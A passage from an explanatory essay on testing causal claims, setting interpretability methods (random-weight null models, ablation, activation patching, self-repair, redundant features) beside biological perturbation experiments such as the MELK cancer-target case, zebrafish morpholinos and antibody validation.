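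*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in neural networks. Here the equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which contains no learned mechanism. In one demonstration, Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised version of BERT, an early language model from Google. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these weak correlations.

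A probe can predict sentiment better than chance even from the activations of random layers, because those layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them. The probe can still learn from its labels that the word "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network did not compute the sentiment. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this effect, because the activations do contain information that predicts sentiment.

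Other methods have similar failures. Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which researchers found plausible circuits in random networks. They also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that looked interpretable. One likely reason is that text itself has structure, so a feature that activates strongly on a single word looks meaningful whether or not the network uses that word.

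Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Their baselines fixed either the directions of the features or the pattern of when they are active to random values. The results were close to those of fully trained autoencoders:

| Test | Random baseline | Trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
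| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a property from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A high score on these tests is not evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Trained autoencoders may still find something real, since the scores may not distinguish a good method from a bad one, as in the dispute over cell models.

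Méloux and colleagues sort the ways in which an explanation can fail into four groups, which apply to feature F as follows:

- Estimation error: F changes with the sample of statements or the random seed, or the researcher tried many features without correcting for it.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen form fits badly, for example because no single direction represents falsehood.
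- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the data cannot single out F.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher shows that a probe can read falsehood from the activations, and reports that the network computes it.

Standard statistics can handle estimation error, and comparison with random networks catches much of the mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the deepest problem. Comparison with random networks does not solve it, because F and a rival direction may both outperform every random network.

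### Testing a probe against random networks

The test that Méloux and colleagues propose runs the whole analysis again on B randomised copies of the network. If k of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe for falsehood scores 80% on a set of statements, half of which are false, so guessing gives 50%. The researcher randomises the network 20 times and trains a new probe on each copy. These probes average 74%, and none reaches 80%. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its probe would have a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

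The probe beats guessing by 30 points, but the random networks beat guessing by 24 on average, so training adds 6 points. The p-value does not measure the size of this gain. With 20 random networks, the p-value cannot go below 1/21, however good the probe is. With 200, it would fall to 1/201 if none reached 80%, but the gain would still be 6 points if their average stayed at 74%.

In this example, the random network's 74% should worry the researcher. Nobody can tell from the words "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" that the statement is false without knowing where the tower is, so a random network should score close to 50% on places that were not in the probe's training data. A much higher score suggests that something else in the dataset predicts the answer. For example, the false statements may mention Rome more often than the true ones do. The researcher can check for this by training a simple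 classifier on the words alone, and should then balance the dataset before interpreting F.

Méloux and colleagues applied their test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

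The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers slightly improved on the embeddings and did clearly better than the random layers by the end of the network, so most of the location information was already in the embeddings and the trained layers added a little more.

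A network that fails the test may still contain the information. The BERT layers that did no better than random ones do hold information about parts of speech, and the network may well use it. But much of that information is available from the words themselves, and the result is evidence against the claim that those layers computed it.

### Choosing a null model

A null model is a version of the system or data in which the claimed structure is known to be absent. Each null model removes something different, so the right choice depends on the claim. Most of the nulls below come from Méloux and colleagues and are applied here to feature F.

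| What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Shuffles the true and false labels and refits the probe | Could the probe score this well on meaningless labels? |
| Randomises all the weights | Does the result depend on anything the network learned? |
| Randomises the layers but keeps the embeddings | Do the layers add anything to what the embeddings already hold? |
| Randomises one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
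| Applies a random rotation to the activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Uses a partly trained copy of the network | Had the property already appeared earlier in training? |

Shuffled labels are a weak test for most claims about F. A probe that detects the word "Rome" will easily outperform one trained on shuffled labels, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the wording. A network with random weights keeps that link, so it is the better control when wording is the suspected confounder.

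Some null models are uninformative for a given method. For example, randomly rotating a model's activations doesn't test whether F is real if the method is an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can score just as well once its weights are rotated to match. The rotation is useful for testing a claim that a particular neuron represents falsehood, because it mixes that neuron with all the others.

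Most of these tests take little compute. A researcher can copy a network and randomise it in software, and Méloux and colleagues point out that several of the nulls need only a single run of the network over the data. Sparse autoencoders take more compute to test, because the researcher has to train a new one for every random network.

Biologists have no equivalent of a network with random weights, because nobody can build a T cell that has all the usual genes but random connections between them. An experimenter can only rule out suspected causes one at a time, and every added control takes more guide RNAs, cells and sequencing. Sequencing also destroys the cell, so the experimenter can't measure the same cell with and without the perturbation and has to compare groups of cells that may differ in other ways, such as the phase of the cell cycle. An interpretability researcher, by contrast,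 can run exactly the same statements through the trained network and every randomised copy.

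## Changing one part and measuring the effect

Even if a probe outperforms every random network, the model may not use F when it answers. To test whether it does, researchers have to perturb the model, just as biologists have to perturb a cell to test whether gene A switches on gene B. The result can mislead them, because a perturbation may have an effect only because it changed something other than its target, or may have no effect because other parts compensated.

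### The steps of a gene perturbation

Suppose a biologist uses CRISPRi to test whether gene A switches on gene B in T cells. The biologist needs several guide RNAs, because a single guide can also bind to similar sequences elsewhere in the genome and lower B that way. Guides with different sequences tend to bind to different wrong places, so if four guides against A all lower B, the loss of A is the most likely common cause.

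In a neural network, the researcher can estimate F's direction several times from different sets of statements and ablate F in different ways. Zero ablation sets F to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input chosen at random. If only one of these changes the answer, the effect may come from the ablation method rather than the loss of F.

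The biologist then checks that the guides lowered A, because a guide that lowers A by only 10% hardly tests the claim. Perturb-seq measures RNA from A and B in the same cells, but A's protein can last for days after its RNA is gone, so it is better to measure the protein as well.

Ablating F in software always removes that direction completely, but the activations may carry the same information in other directions, and later layers may recompute it. Researchers should train new probes after the ablation, at the same layer and at later ones. If any of these probes still separates true statements from false ones, the ablation removed F but not the model's information about falsehood.

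Non-targeting guides control for the delivery of the CRISPR machinery. Cutting DNA can itself slow a cell's growth, so experiments with the original form of CRISPR also include guides that cut at a harmless site. The equivalent control for F is to remove a random direction that changes the activations by as much as removing F does. Both fields also need a positive control, a part whose loss should have an obvious effect. If disabling that part changes nothing, the experiment could not have detected an effect of A or F either.

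The biologist then runs a dose series, changing a few letters of a guide so that it binds less firmly and lowers A by perhaps 25%, 50% or 75%. B should fall as A falls, though not always in proportion. A cell may make more A than it needs, in which case B stays level until A is nearly gone. If B drops by the same amount at every dose, something other than A is probably responsible. An interpretability researcher can similarly remove a quarter, a half or all of F. Reversing F or multiplying it by ten is just as easy, but produces activations that never occur in the network's normal use.

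Finally, the biologist tries to rescue B by giving the cells an extra copy of A. This copy has a different promoter (the stretch of DNA where copying into RNA starts), so the guides cannot block it. If B recovers, the loss of A caused the drop. If the guides had lowered B by hitting some other gene, extra A would probably not help. A version of A that cannot bind DNA serves as a control, since it should not restore B.

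In a network, a rescue that puts the same numbers back undoes the ablation exactly, so the old answer is certain to return. Inserting F's value from a different false statement is more informative. If F encodes only that a statement is false, its value from a false statement about Mount Everest should restore the answer "No" to the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The researcher can also leave F out of the earlier layers and restore it only at the later layer thought to use it. If the answer returns, that layer is enough to carry F's effect.

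### Necessity and sufficiency in activation patching

Activation patching usually compares a clean run, in which the model shows the behaviour of interest, with a corrupted run on a changed input. Suppose M, again the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No", is 4 in the clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and −1 in the corrupted run on "Rome". The researcher inserts one clean activation into the corrupted run, and M rises to 2. The share of the gap that the patch recovers is

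recovery = (M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 3/5 = 60%.

This tests sufficiency, or whether restoring one part is enough to bring back the answer while the rest of the network still works from the corrupted input. To test necessity, the researcher inserts the "Rome" activation into the "Paris" run. If M falls from 4 to 3, the patch removes 20% of the gap.

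A part can score high on one test and low on the other. Suppose two parts both carry the verdict and the model needs only one of them. Restoring either part in the corrupted run brings back the answer, but corrupting either one in the clean run changes nothing. If the model needs both parts, corrupting either one in the clean run destroys the answer, but restoring only one in the corrupted run does not bring it back. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss one of these arrangements.

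The result also depends on the unit of measurement. If the model chooses only between "Yes" and "No", M values of 4, −1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 98%, 27% and 88% for "Yes". Measured in probabilities, the same patch recovers 86% of the gap instead of 60%. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between scores and probabilities can change which parts of a network appear most important.

They also point out that a proposed circuit may not need every part, even if every part has a high patching score. To test this, they describe a minimality check, in which removing any one part should make the circuit worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. If two parts can stand in for each other, each will fail this check when removed alone, even if the circuit needs at least one of them.

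In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) applied several of these tests to a task whose correct procedure is known. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 or more kinds. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could read nesting depth from the activations, but ablating the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

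Sharma and his co-authors then blocked the network's attention to the matching open bracket. Accuracy on brackets at least ten positions apart fell by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking a random connection instead lowered it by 0.014. Patching pointed to the same step. Inserting clean activations before the second layer's attention recovered essentially nothing, while inserting them after it recovered everything.

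The depth result shows how easily a researcher can conclude too much from an ablation that has no effect. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the numbers used to compute the second layer's attention, they found that the depth and distance directions influence where it attends. So the network probably uses this information, even though removing it at another point did no harm.

### Testing a model's predictions about enhancers

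Perturbations can also test thousands of a computational model's predictions together. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that raise the activity of genes, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of DNA letters away, and biologists often do not know which gene an enhancer acts on. Fulco, Nasser and colleagues (2019), in *Activity-by-contact model of enhancer–promoter regulation from thousands of CRISPR perturbations*, proposed a simple rule for an enhancer's share of the control over a gene:

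share = (activity × contact) / (sum of activity × contact over all elements within 5 million letters).

The model estimates an enhancer's activity from how open its DNA is and from a chemical mark typical of active enhancers. Contact is how often the enhancer touches the gene's promoter in the folded DNA. An enhancer with an activity of 10 and a contact of 0.2 has a product of 2. If the products of all the elements near the gene add up to 8, the model predicts that silencing this enhancer will lower the gene's expression by about 25%.

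To test the rule, Fulco and colleagues gave K562 leukaemia cells guides targeting hundreds of candidate enhancers, about one guide per cell. They labelled the RNA of one gene with fluorescent tags, sorted the cells into six groups by brightness, and sequenced the guides in each group. A guide that is common among the dim cells has lowered the gene's expression. The candidates had a median of 55 guides each, which the researchers compared with hundreds of negative controls. They kept CRISPRi active for only 48 hours to limit indirect effects.

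With data from earlier experiments, this gave 3,863 pairs of a gene and a distant element. In 109 of them, silencing the element clearly lowered the gene's expression. With its threshold set to find 70% of these 109 links, the model was right in 59% of its predictions. Assigning each element to the nearest active gene found 37% of the links and was right 47% of the time. On a summary score where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get about 0.03, the model scored 0.65 and distance alone scored 0.39.

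The model also did well in five other human and mouse cell types, with a score of 0.73. When Fulco and his co-authors used the K562 predictions for the other human cell types, the score dropped to 0.11. The model's success therefore depends on measurements from the right cell type, not on general facts such as which enhancers lie close to which genes.

A pair with no significant effect counted as unlinked only if the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a 25% change. This rule is stricter than treating every insignificant result as negative, but the median effect among the significant pairs was only 22%, so some of the "unlinked" pairs are probably weak links that the experiment missed.

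Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues (2026), in *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions*, trained ENCODE-rE2G, a successor to the activity-by-contact model, on 10,356 pairs from CRISPR experiments. It scored 0.66, against 0.56 for a version of the older model with comparable input data. In further experiments on five cell types, 53% of its predicted links were real, close to the 55% on its training data. It missed three well-known enhancers that lie nearly 2 million DNA letters from their gene.

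The perturbation data used as the standard also have limits. Gschwind et al. note that CRISPRi does not distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, and may miss elements that switch a gene on but are not needed to keep it on. A model trained on such data can reproduce these errors, and testing it on more data of the same kind will not reveal them.

Another way to test the rule is to change contact itself. Earlier experiments removed proteins that help fold DNA into loops, and gene activity barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that depends on contact. *Quantitative changes in 3D contact predict changes in enhancer-promoter regulation* reports that when one of these proteins, cohesin, is removed, the size of the change in contact does predict the change in regulation.

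Interpretability researchers often estimate a feature's influence in a similar way, by multiplying its strength by the weight of its connection to a later part of the model. They could test these estimates the way Fulco and his co-authors did. This would mean ablating thousands of features, including many with low estimates, and deciding beforehand how small an effect counts as none. They should also compare the estimates with a trivial rule, such as assuming that the strongest features matter most.

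### A simulated knockout in a tumour

Claims about tissue are harder to test, because a change in one cell can affect its neighbours. In *Celcomen*, Megas, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a program that learns from spatial transcriptomics how genes depend on each other within cells and between neighbouring cells. It can simulate a knockout, the complete loss of a gene. When they simulated the loss of interferon, an immune signal, in one cell of a human brain tumour, the program predicted that related genes would become less active in that cell and in its neighbours. The prediction agrees with what biologists know about interferon, but nobody had tested it by perturbing the tumour itself.

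Megas and his co-authors then compared simulated knockouts with real ones. The real ones came from an earlier experiment on mice with lung cancer, in which some tumours lacked the gene Tgfbr2 and others lacked Jak2. The researchers trained Celcomen on tumour tissue without a gene-specific knockout, and left out the areas next to the knockout tumours to keep information from those tumours out of the training data. They then simulated the loss of Tgfbr2 and ranked 377 genes by predicted change. This ranking correlated with the ranking in the real tumours better than shuffled rankings did. The simulated loss of Jak2 also matched the real one.

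However, if tumours respond similarly whichever gene they lose, as perturbed cells often do, a program that predicts only this shared response will also beat shuffled rankings. It would be more convincing if the simulated loss of Tgfbr2 matched tumours without Tgfbr2 better than tumours without Jak2. The measurements also came from spots of 1 to 30 cells, so they cannot test what Celcomen infers about effects within single cells.

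Megas and colleagues acknowledge that Celcomen is also limited by learning from unperturbed tissue. Such data mostly show which genes are linked, but not which one acts on the other.

A newer technique, Perturb-FISH, images guide RNAs and gene activity together in intact tissue, so researchers can see both the perturbed cell and its neighbours. In *spaGFM is a scalable graph foundation model for spatial transcriptomics analyses*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) tested their own program, spaGFM, on data from a Perturb-FISH experiment on tumours. On the 24 test cases that all four compared programs could handle, spaGFM predicted the effects of perturbations significantly better than Celcomen and GEARS. It also predicted effects for genes outside the experiment, and some of those effects depended on whether T cells were nearby. The researchers present these predictions as hypotheses to test.

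*AI and computational methods for reconstructing cell-state-specific gene regulatory networks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) also ranks simulated perturbations below experimental ones as evidence, because deleting a link in a computer model only approximates the loss of a gene. Similarly, when an interpretability researcher traces a circuit in a simplified copy of a network, editing the copy yields a prediction that the researcher still has to test on the original network.

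### When the perturbation hits something else

Many cancer cells turned out not to need MELK, an enzyme that researchers had pursued as a cancer drug target for more than a decade. Many tumours produce MELK in large amounts, and *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer* lists 33 articles that linked it to cancer, the first from 2005. Much of the evidence came from RNA interference (RNAi), an older technique that destroys the RNA of a chosen gene. RNAi against MELK stopped cancer cells from multiplying, as did OTS167, a drug designed to block the enzyme. Four clinical trials of the drug followed.

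Lin, Giuliano and colleagues disabled the gene MELK with seven CRISPR guides (*CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, 2017). They used three guides that cut at a harmless site as negative controls. Sequencing showed that the MELK guides had damaged the gene in a median of 80% of the DNA copies, and protein measurements confirmed the loss. In one melanoma cell line, the cells with MELK guides doubled every 16.8 hours and the controls every 16.9 hours.

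To give the cells less time to adapt, Lin and her co-authors also mixed cells that had received a guide with cells that had not, and tracked their proportions from the third day. If cells need the gene a guide targets, those with the guide become rarer. In seven breast cancer cell lines, cells with guides against two genes needed to copy DNA became 5 to 100 times rarer. Cells with MELK guides became at most 2.5 times rarer, and those with guides for the harmless site typically became 1.2 to 2 times rarer. Six lines from other cancers gave similar results, so none of the 13 lines needed MELK to grow.

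They also gave OTS167 to cells without MELK. If the drug worked by blocking MELK, these cells should have resisted it. In one breast cancer line, halving growth took an average of 10 nanomolar in cells with MELK and 11 nanomolar in cells with damaged MELK. The drug therefore worked mainly through something else, although the experiment does not rule out that blocking MELK adds to the effect.

RNAi probably misled the earlier researchers because it often destroys RNA from genes other than its target. In one screen that Lin and colleagues cite, all 34 top candidates had lowered expression of the same unintended gene. The usual check that RNAi has worked is also unreliable for MELK, because cells make most of it when they divide. Anything that stops cells from dividing will lower MELK, and a researcher may mistake that drop for evidence that the RNAi worked.

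A follow-up paper, *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity but is not required*, attributes the high levels of MELK in tumours to the many dividing cells they contain, which is the simplest explanation. The dispute is not entirely over. *The role of MELK in cancer* (Jangir, Patidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that losing MELK makes little difference to crowded cells but impairs the growth of colonies from sparse ones.

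Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, extended the approach from MELK to ten drugs aimed at six proteins (the count is from *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy*). They found that some of these targets were also not essential for cancer cells and that some of the drugs worked through other proteins. One drug, OTS964, was supposed to block PBK but killed cells by blocking CDK11. The team grew cells that resisted the drug, found mutations in the gene for CDK11, and showed that introducing such a mutation was enough to make other cells resistant. This is a form of rescue, because a version of CDK11 that the drug cannot block restores growth.

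Interventions on neural networks can also have unintended effects, though stray guides are not the cause. Suppose F averages 6 on false statements and 4 on true ones. Zero ablation sets F to 0, far outside its normal range, so the answer may change only because later layers were never trained on such activations. Mean ablation sets F to 5, which removes the difference between true and false statements but keeps F within its normal range. A badly chosen corrupted input can cause the same problem in patching. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is a better choice than a string of random words, because the model processes it much like any other sentence.

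Patching can mislead even when both inputs are ordinary sentences. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an illusion that can arise from patching a single direction. Suppose direction U has a value of 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, but no later layer uses it. Direction W would push the answer towards "Yes", but its value is 0 for both true and false statements. Neither direction affects the model's answers to these statements.

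A researcher who searches for the direction with the largest patching effect may find the diagonal halfway between U and W. The true and false runs differ by 4 along U and do not differ along W, so patching along the diagonal changes each by 2. In the run on the false statement, U goes from −2 to 0 and W goes from 0 to 2, and the model switches to "Yes". The diagonal separates true statements from false ones and controls the answer, even though the model normally uses neither U nor W to reach its answer.

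Further patches would reveal the problem, because patching U or W alone has no effect, and neither does replacing the whole activation, which moves U by 4 and leaves W at 0. If one direction has a larger effect than the activation that contains it, the patch may have activated a route that is normally inactive.

Makelov and his co-authors found such directions in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some sound explanations also fit the definition of the illusion, so a failed check is a reason to suspect an explanation but doesn't prove it wrong. Biologists run a similar risk when they force a cell to make far more of a transcription factor than usual. The extra protein may bind to additional DNA sites and switch on genes that it does not normally regulate.

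### When other parts take over

For years, biologists studied zebrafish genes by injecting embryos with morpholinos, synthetic molecules that stick to a gene's RNA and stop the cell from using it. Kok and colleagues (2015) compared published results from this method with fish that carried mutations in the same genes. About 80% of the defects seen after morpholino injection did not appear in the mutants, a difference large enough to make biologists reconsider both methods.

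One explanation is that morpholinos often damage embryos through off-target effects. Rossi and colleagues (2015) found a different explanation for a gene called egfl7. Morpholinos against it caused severe blood vessel defects, while mutants looked normal. The researchers then injected the morpholino into the mutants, which were less sensitive to it than normal fish. Off-target effects should have harmed both equally, so most of the harm in normal fish came from the loss of egfl7.

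In the mutants, several related genes had compensated by becoming more active than in normal fish. Adding products of these genes to fish with the morpholino reduced the defects. CRISPRi against egfl7 damaged the blood vessels without raising the activity of the related genes. El-Brolosy and colleagues (2019) later traced this kind of compensation to the breakdown of faulty RNA from the mutated gene, which can raise the activity of genes with similar sequences.

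In both the MELK and egfl7 cases, a temporary method causes a defect and a permanent mutation does not. The informative experiment in each was to apply the suspect agent to a cell or animal that already lacked its target. OTS167 was just as toxic without MELK, which pointed to an off-target effect, while the morpholino did less harm without egfl7, which pointed to compensation. A researcher who steers a model along F can run a similar test by blocking the connections through which F is thought to act. If steering still changes the answer with those connections blocked, it works by another route.

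Language models also compensate for lost parts. McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model and found that a later attention layer often made up for part of the loss. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked word, also lowered it less. The model compensated even though its developers had not switched off random parts of it during training, which engineers sometimes do and which would encourage backups.

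Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text and not only on special tasks. The repair was usually incomplete, sometimes overshot, and varied a great deal between prompts. Hu and colleagues conclude that a measured effect reflects both the ablated part and how the rest of the system responds.

Some self-repair occurs because a transformer rescales its final activations to a standard size before producing its scores. Suppose one head contributes 3 units in one direction and everything else contributes 4 units at right angles to it, so the total length is 5. After dividing by that length, the contribution from everything else is 4/5 = 0.8. Without the head, the length is 4 and that contribution becomes 4/4 = 1, an increase of 25%, although no other part has changed what it computes.

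Compensation in a mutant fish requires changes in gene activity, which take time, while self-repair in a network happens within a single run, with no change to the weights. A closer counterpart to the fish would be a model that engineers ablate and then train further, since the training could change the weights to compensate for the missing part.

### Two parts that can replace each other

Redundancy is simpler than compensation because both parts are active from the start. Suppose features F1 and F2 each have a strength of 3 on false statements, and the model answers "No" whenever their strengths add up to more than 2.

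| What the researcher ablates | F1 | F2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 6 | No |
| F1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |
| F2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | No |
| F1 and F2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Ablating either feature alone doesn't change the answer, so a researcher who tests features one at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. Ablating both reverses the answer. In the cell version, either of two transcription factors is enough to keep B active, so B falls only when the biologist lowers both.

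Self-repair can produce the same four answers. Suppose F2 is normally 0 and rises to 3 only when F1 is missing. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by measuring F2 after ablating F1, or by ablating F1 while holding F2 at its original value. In the second test, the answer changes to "Yes" if F2 was a backup, because it is held at 0, and stays "No" if F2 was active all along. Biologists can measure the second gene too, but they can rarely hold its activity fixed.

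Wang and colleagues (2023) found backups of this sort in GPT-2 small. They gave it sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". Three attention heads were mainly responsible for copying the right name. When the researchers ablated all three, other heads took over, and the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%.

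Researchers should not assume that similar parts of a system are redundant. Gschwind and colleagues silenced seven enhancers of the gene MYC in all 21 possible pairs. Redundancy would make the joint effect of silencing two enhancers larger than the sum of their separate effects, but in 19 pairs it was significantly smaller. A smaller joint effect is expected if enhancers multiply each other's effects. For example, if two enhancers each double a gene's activity, silencing one reduces activity by 50%, while silencing both reduces it by 75%, which is less than the 100% obtained by adding the separate effects.

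Networks that learn the same task can also differ in how much they depend on one path for information. Sharma and colleagues trained four copies of a small transformer to match verbs to their subjects in English sentences. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three copies, but not in the fourth.

Testing every pair of features soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and it can miss groups of three or more that compensate for one another. A better plan is to ablate F, train a new probe on what remains, and add the direction it finds to the next ablation. If the answer changes after a few rounds, the researcher has found a redundant group. But each round removes more of the activations, so the researcher also has to ablate a random group of directions of the same size as a control.

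### What a null result supports

A null result supports a claim about one perturbation under the conditions of the experiment. For F, the claim might be that removing this direction at layer 12 changed the answers to these statements by less than 8% of the gap between true and false. The 8% has to come from the uncertainty of the measurement. Suppose the gap is 5 points and the ablation moves the score by 0.1 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.4. The largest plausible effect is then 0.4 out of 5, or 8%. An interval from −3 to 3 would also include zero, but it would be consistent with an effect of more than half the gap.

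The researchers concluded that the 13 cell lines they tested do not need MELK to multiply in a dish, and their null result is strong evidence for this. They confirmed that the protein was gone, their positive controls had large effects, and seven guides gave consistent results across the cell lines, although they ran each of the 91 competition tests only once. They did not rule out that MELK matters in a living animal, or that related enzymes take over its function when it is missing.

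Whether MELK does nothing or has a backup hardly mattered for the drug trials. If cancer cells can grow without MELK, a drug that blocks only MELK is unlikely to help patients on its own. Similarly, an engineer who hoped to stop a behaviour by ablating F can give up that plan after a well-controlled null result. But to claim that the model does not use F at all, a researcher would also have to look for backups, hold later parts at their original values, and ablate F together with any features that carry the same information.

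## Checking a result with an independent method

A perturbation experiment can mislead even when the perturbation works, because the measurements can be wrong. Suppose a biologist lowers the expression of gene A in T cells and then measures A's protein with a reagent that also detects another protein. It will look as if A's protein is still there. Repeating the experiment with the same reagent will usually repeat the error, so biologists also try to measure the same thing in a different way.

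Biologists call a second measurement orthogonal if its errors have different causes from those of the first. Using a different machine is not enough. Single-cell RNA sequencing and spatial transcriptomics work very differently, but both count RNA, so neither can reveal that a cell copies a gene into RNA without making the gene's protein.

### How much a second method adds

Suppose two methods each report a link between genes in 5% of the cases where no link exists. If their errors are independent, both will report a false link in 0.25% of those cases (0.05 × 0.05). If instead half of each method's errors come from a cause that produces the same errors in both, such as mislabeled cells, both will report a false link in about 2.5% of those cases, ten times as many.

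This difference matters most when few of the candidates are real. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 100 of 1,000 candidate links are real. Each method detects 80% of the real links, and the two methods miss real links independently.

| Who reports the link | Real links | False links | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| Both methods, half of their errors shared | 64 | about 23 | 26% |
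| Both methods, independent errors | 64 | about 2 | 3% |

Requiring the two methods to agree removes 16 real links in either case. If their errors are independent, the remaining list has almost no false links, but if they share half their errors, a quarter of the list is still false. Researchers rarely know what fraction of the errors two methods share, so they have to work out what could go wrong with each method and compare the causes.

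### Five ways to test an antibody

Antibodies are proteins that bind to other molecules. Laboratories buy them to detect a chosen protein, but many commercial antibodies bind the wrong protein or several proteins. Uhlén and colleagues (2016), in *A proposal for validation of antibodies*, recommended five kinds of test. Each has weaknesses, which Biddle, Stylianou and colleagues (2024) describe in *Improving the integrity and reproducibility of research that uses antibodies*:

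- Genetic test: disable the gene for the target protein and see whether the signal disappears. If the researcher only lowers the gene's activity, some protein remains, which makes any leftover signal hard to interpret.
- Comparison with a method that uses no antibody: measure the protein in several samples by mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins from the masses of their fragments, and see whether the antibody's signal rises and falls with it. Testers often measure RNA instead, although RNA and protein levels can differ.
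- Second antibody: use one that binds a different part of the same protein. Suppliers often do not disclose which part an antibody binds.
- Tagged protein: make cells produce the target with a label that the researcher can detect separately. These cells often make far more of the protein than usual, so the antibody can look more selective than it is.
- Capture: pull proteins out of a sample with the antibody and identify them by mass spectrometry. Proteins attached to the target come out with it and can look like off-target binding.

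Companies sell the same antibody under several names. Kahn, Virk and colleagues (2024) warn in *Antibody characterization is critical to enhance reproducibility in biomedical research* that a scientist who checks a result with a second antibody may therefore be comparing an antibody with itself without knowing it. The two results will then agree, but the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

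Uhlén and colleagues did not rank the five tests, but later evidence suggests that some are more informative than others. YCharOS, an open-science project, tested 614 commercial antibodies against 65 proteins, using ordinary cells and cells without the relevant gene. In *Scaling of an antibody validation procedure enables quantification of antibody performance* (2023), Ayoubi, Ryan and colleagues report the results and compare them with the evidence manufacturers had used to recommend each antibody.

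The contrast was greatest for immunofluorescence, in which antibodies make a protein glow under the microscope. Of the antibodies that manufacturers recommended on "orthogonal" evidence, 38% passed the YCharOS test, compared with 80% (16 of 20) of those recommended on genetic evidence. In western blots, which separate proteins by size before the antibody is added, 80% of the orthogonal group and 89% of the genetic group detected the target, although some also detected other proteins. A likely reason for the smaller gap in western blots is that a blot can show a band at the wrong size, while a glowing cell may look much the same whichever protein the antibody binds.

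The comparison somewhat favours genetic evidence, because the YCharOS test is also genetic and may share errors with the manufacturers' genetic tests. Twenty antibodies is also a small sample. But the 38% is hard to attribute to these weaknesses, because an antibody that glows just as brightly in cells without its target is clearly detecting something else.

Part of the problem may be that suppliers use the word "orthogonal" loosely. Biddle, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Inadequate antibody validation places substantial numbers of animal and human tissue samples*, note that many apply it to a comparison of the antibody's signal in a cell line that makes the protein and one that does not. Both readings come from the same antibody, so the comparison will also appear to succeed if the antibody binds another protein that is more common in the first cell line. In a survey of 107 researchers,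 72.0% had used at least one of the recommended tests under this loose definition of "orthogonal", and 58.9% had under a strict one.

Published papers contain even less evidence of testing. The same study examined 760 papers that used antibodies that had failed every YCharOS test, and 640 of them reported no validation. Some of these antibodies may work under conditions YCharOS did not try, but the 640 papers gave no evidence that they do.

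### Probes that detect the wrong gene

Spatial assays can have similar errors. Xenium, a microscopy platform from 10x Genomics, detects RNA with probes that each match a stretch of 40 letters. In *Evidence of off-target probe binding affecting 10x Genomics Xenium gene panels*, Hallinan, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared 2,582 probe sequences for 313 genes in breast tissue with three catalogues of human RNA. For at least 14 of the genes, one or more probes also perfectly matched another protein-coding gene. Searching any one catalogue alone found at most 11 of the 14.

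A matching sequence only predicts that a probe will bind the wrong RNA, so Hallinan and colleagues tested the prediction using data from two sequencing methods applied to the same tumour. Two of the eight probes for the gene APOBEC3B also match the related genes APOBEC3D and APOBEC3F. Xenium detected APOBEC3B in the tumour, but neither sequencing method did. The combined single-cell counts for all three genes had a correlation of 0.42 with the Xenium signal across clusters of cells.

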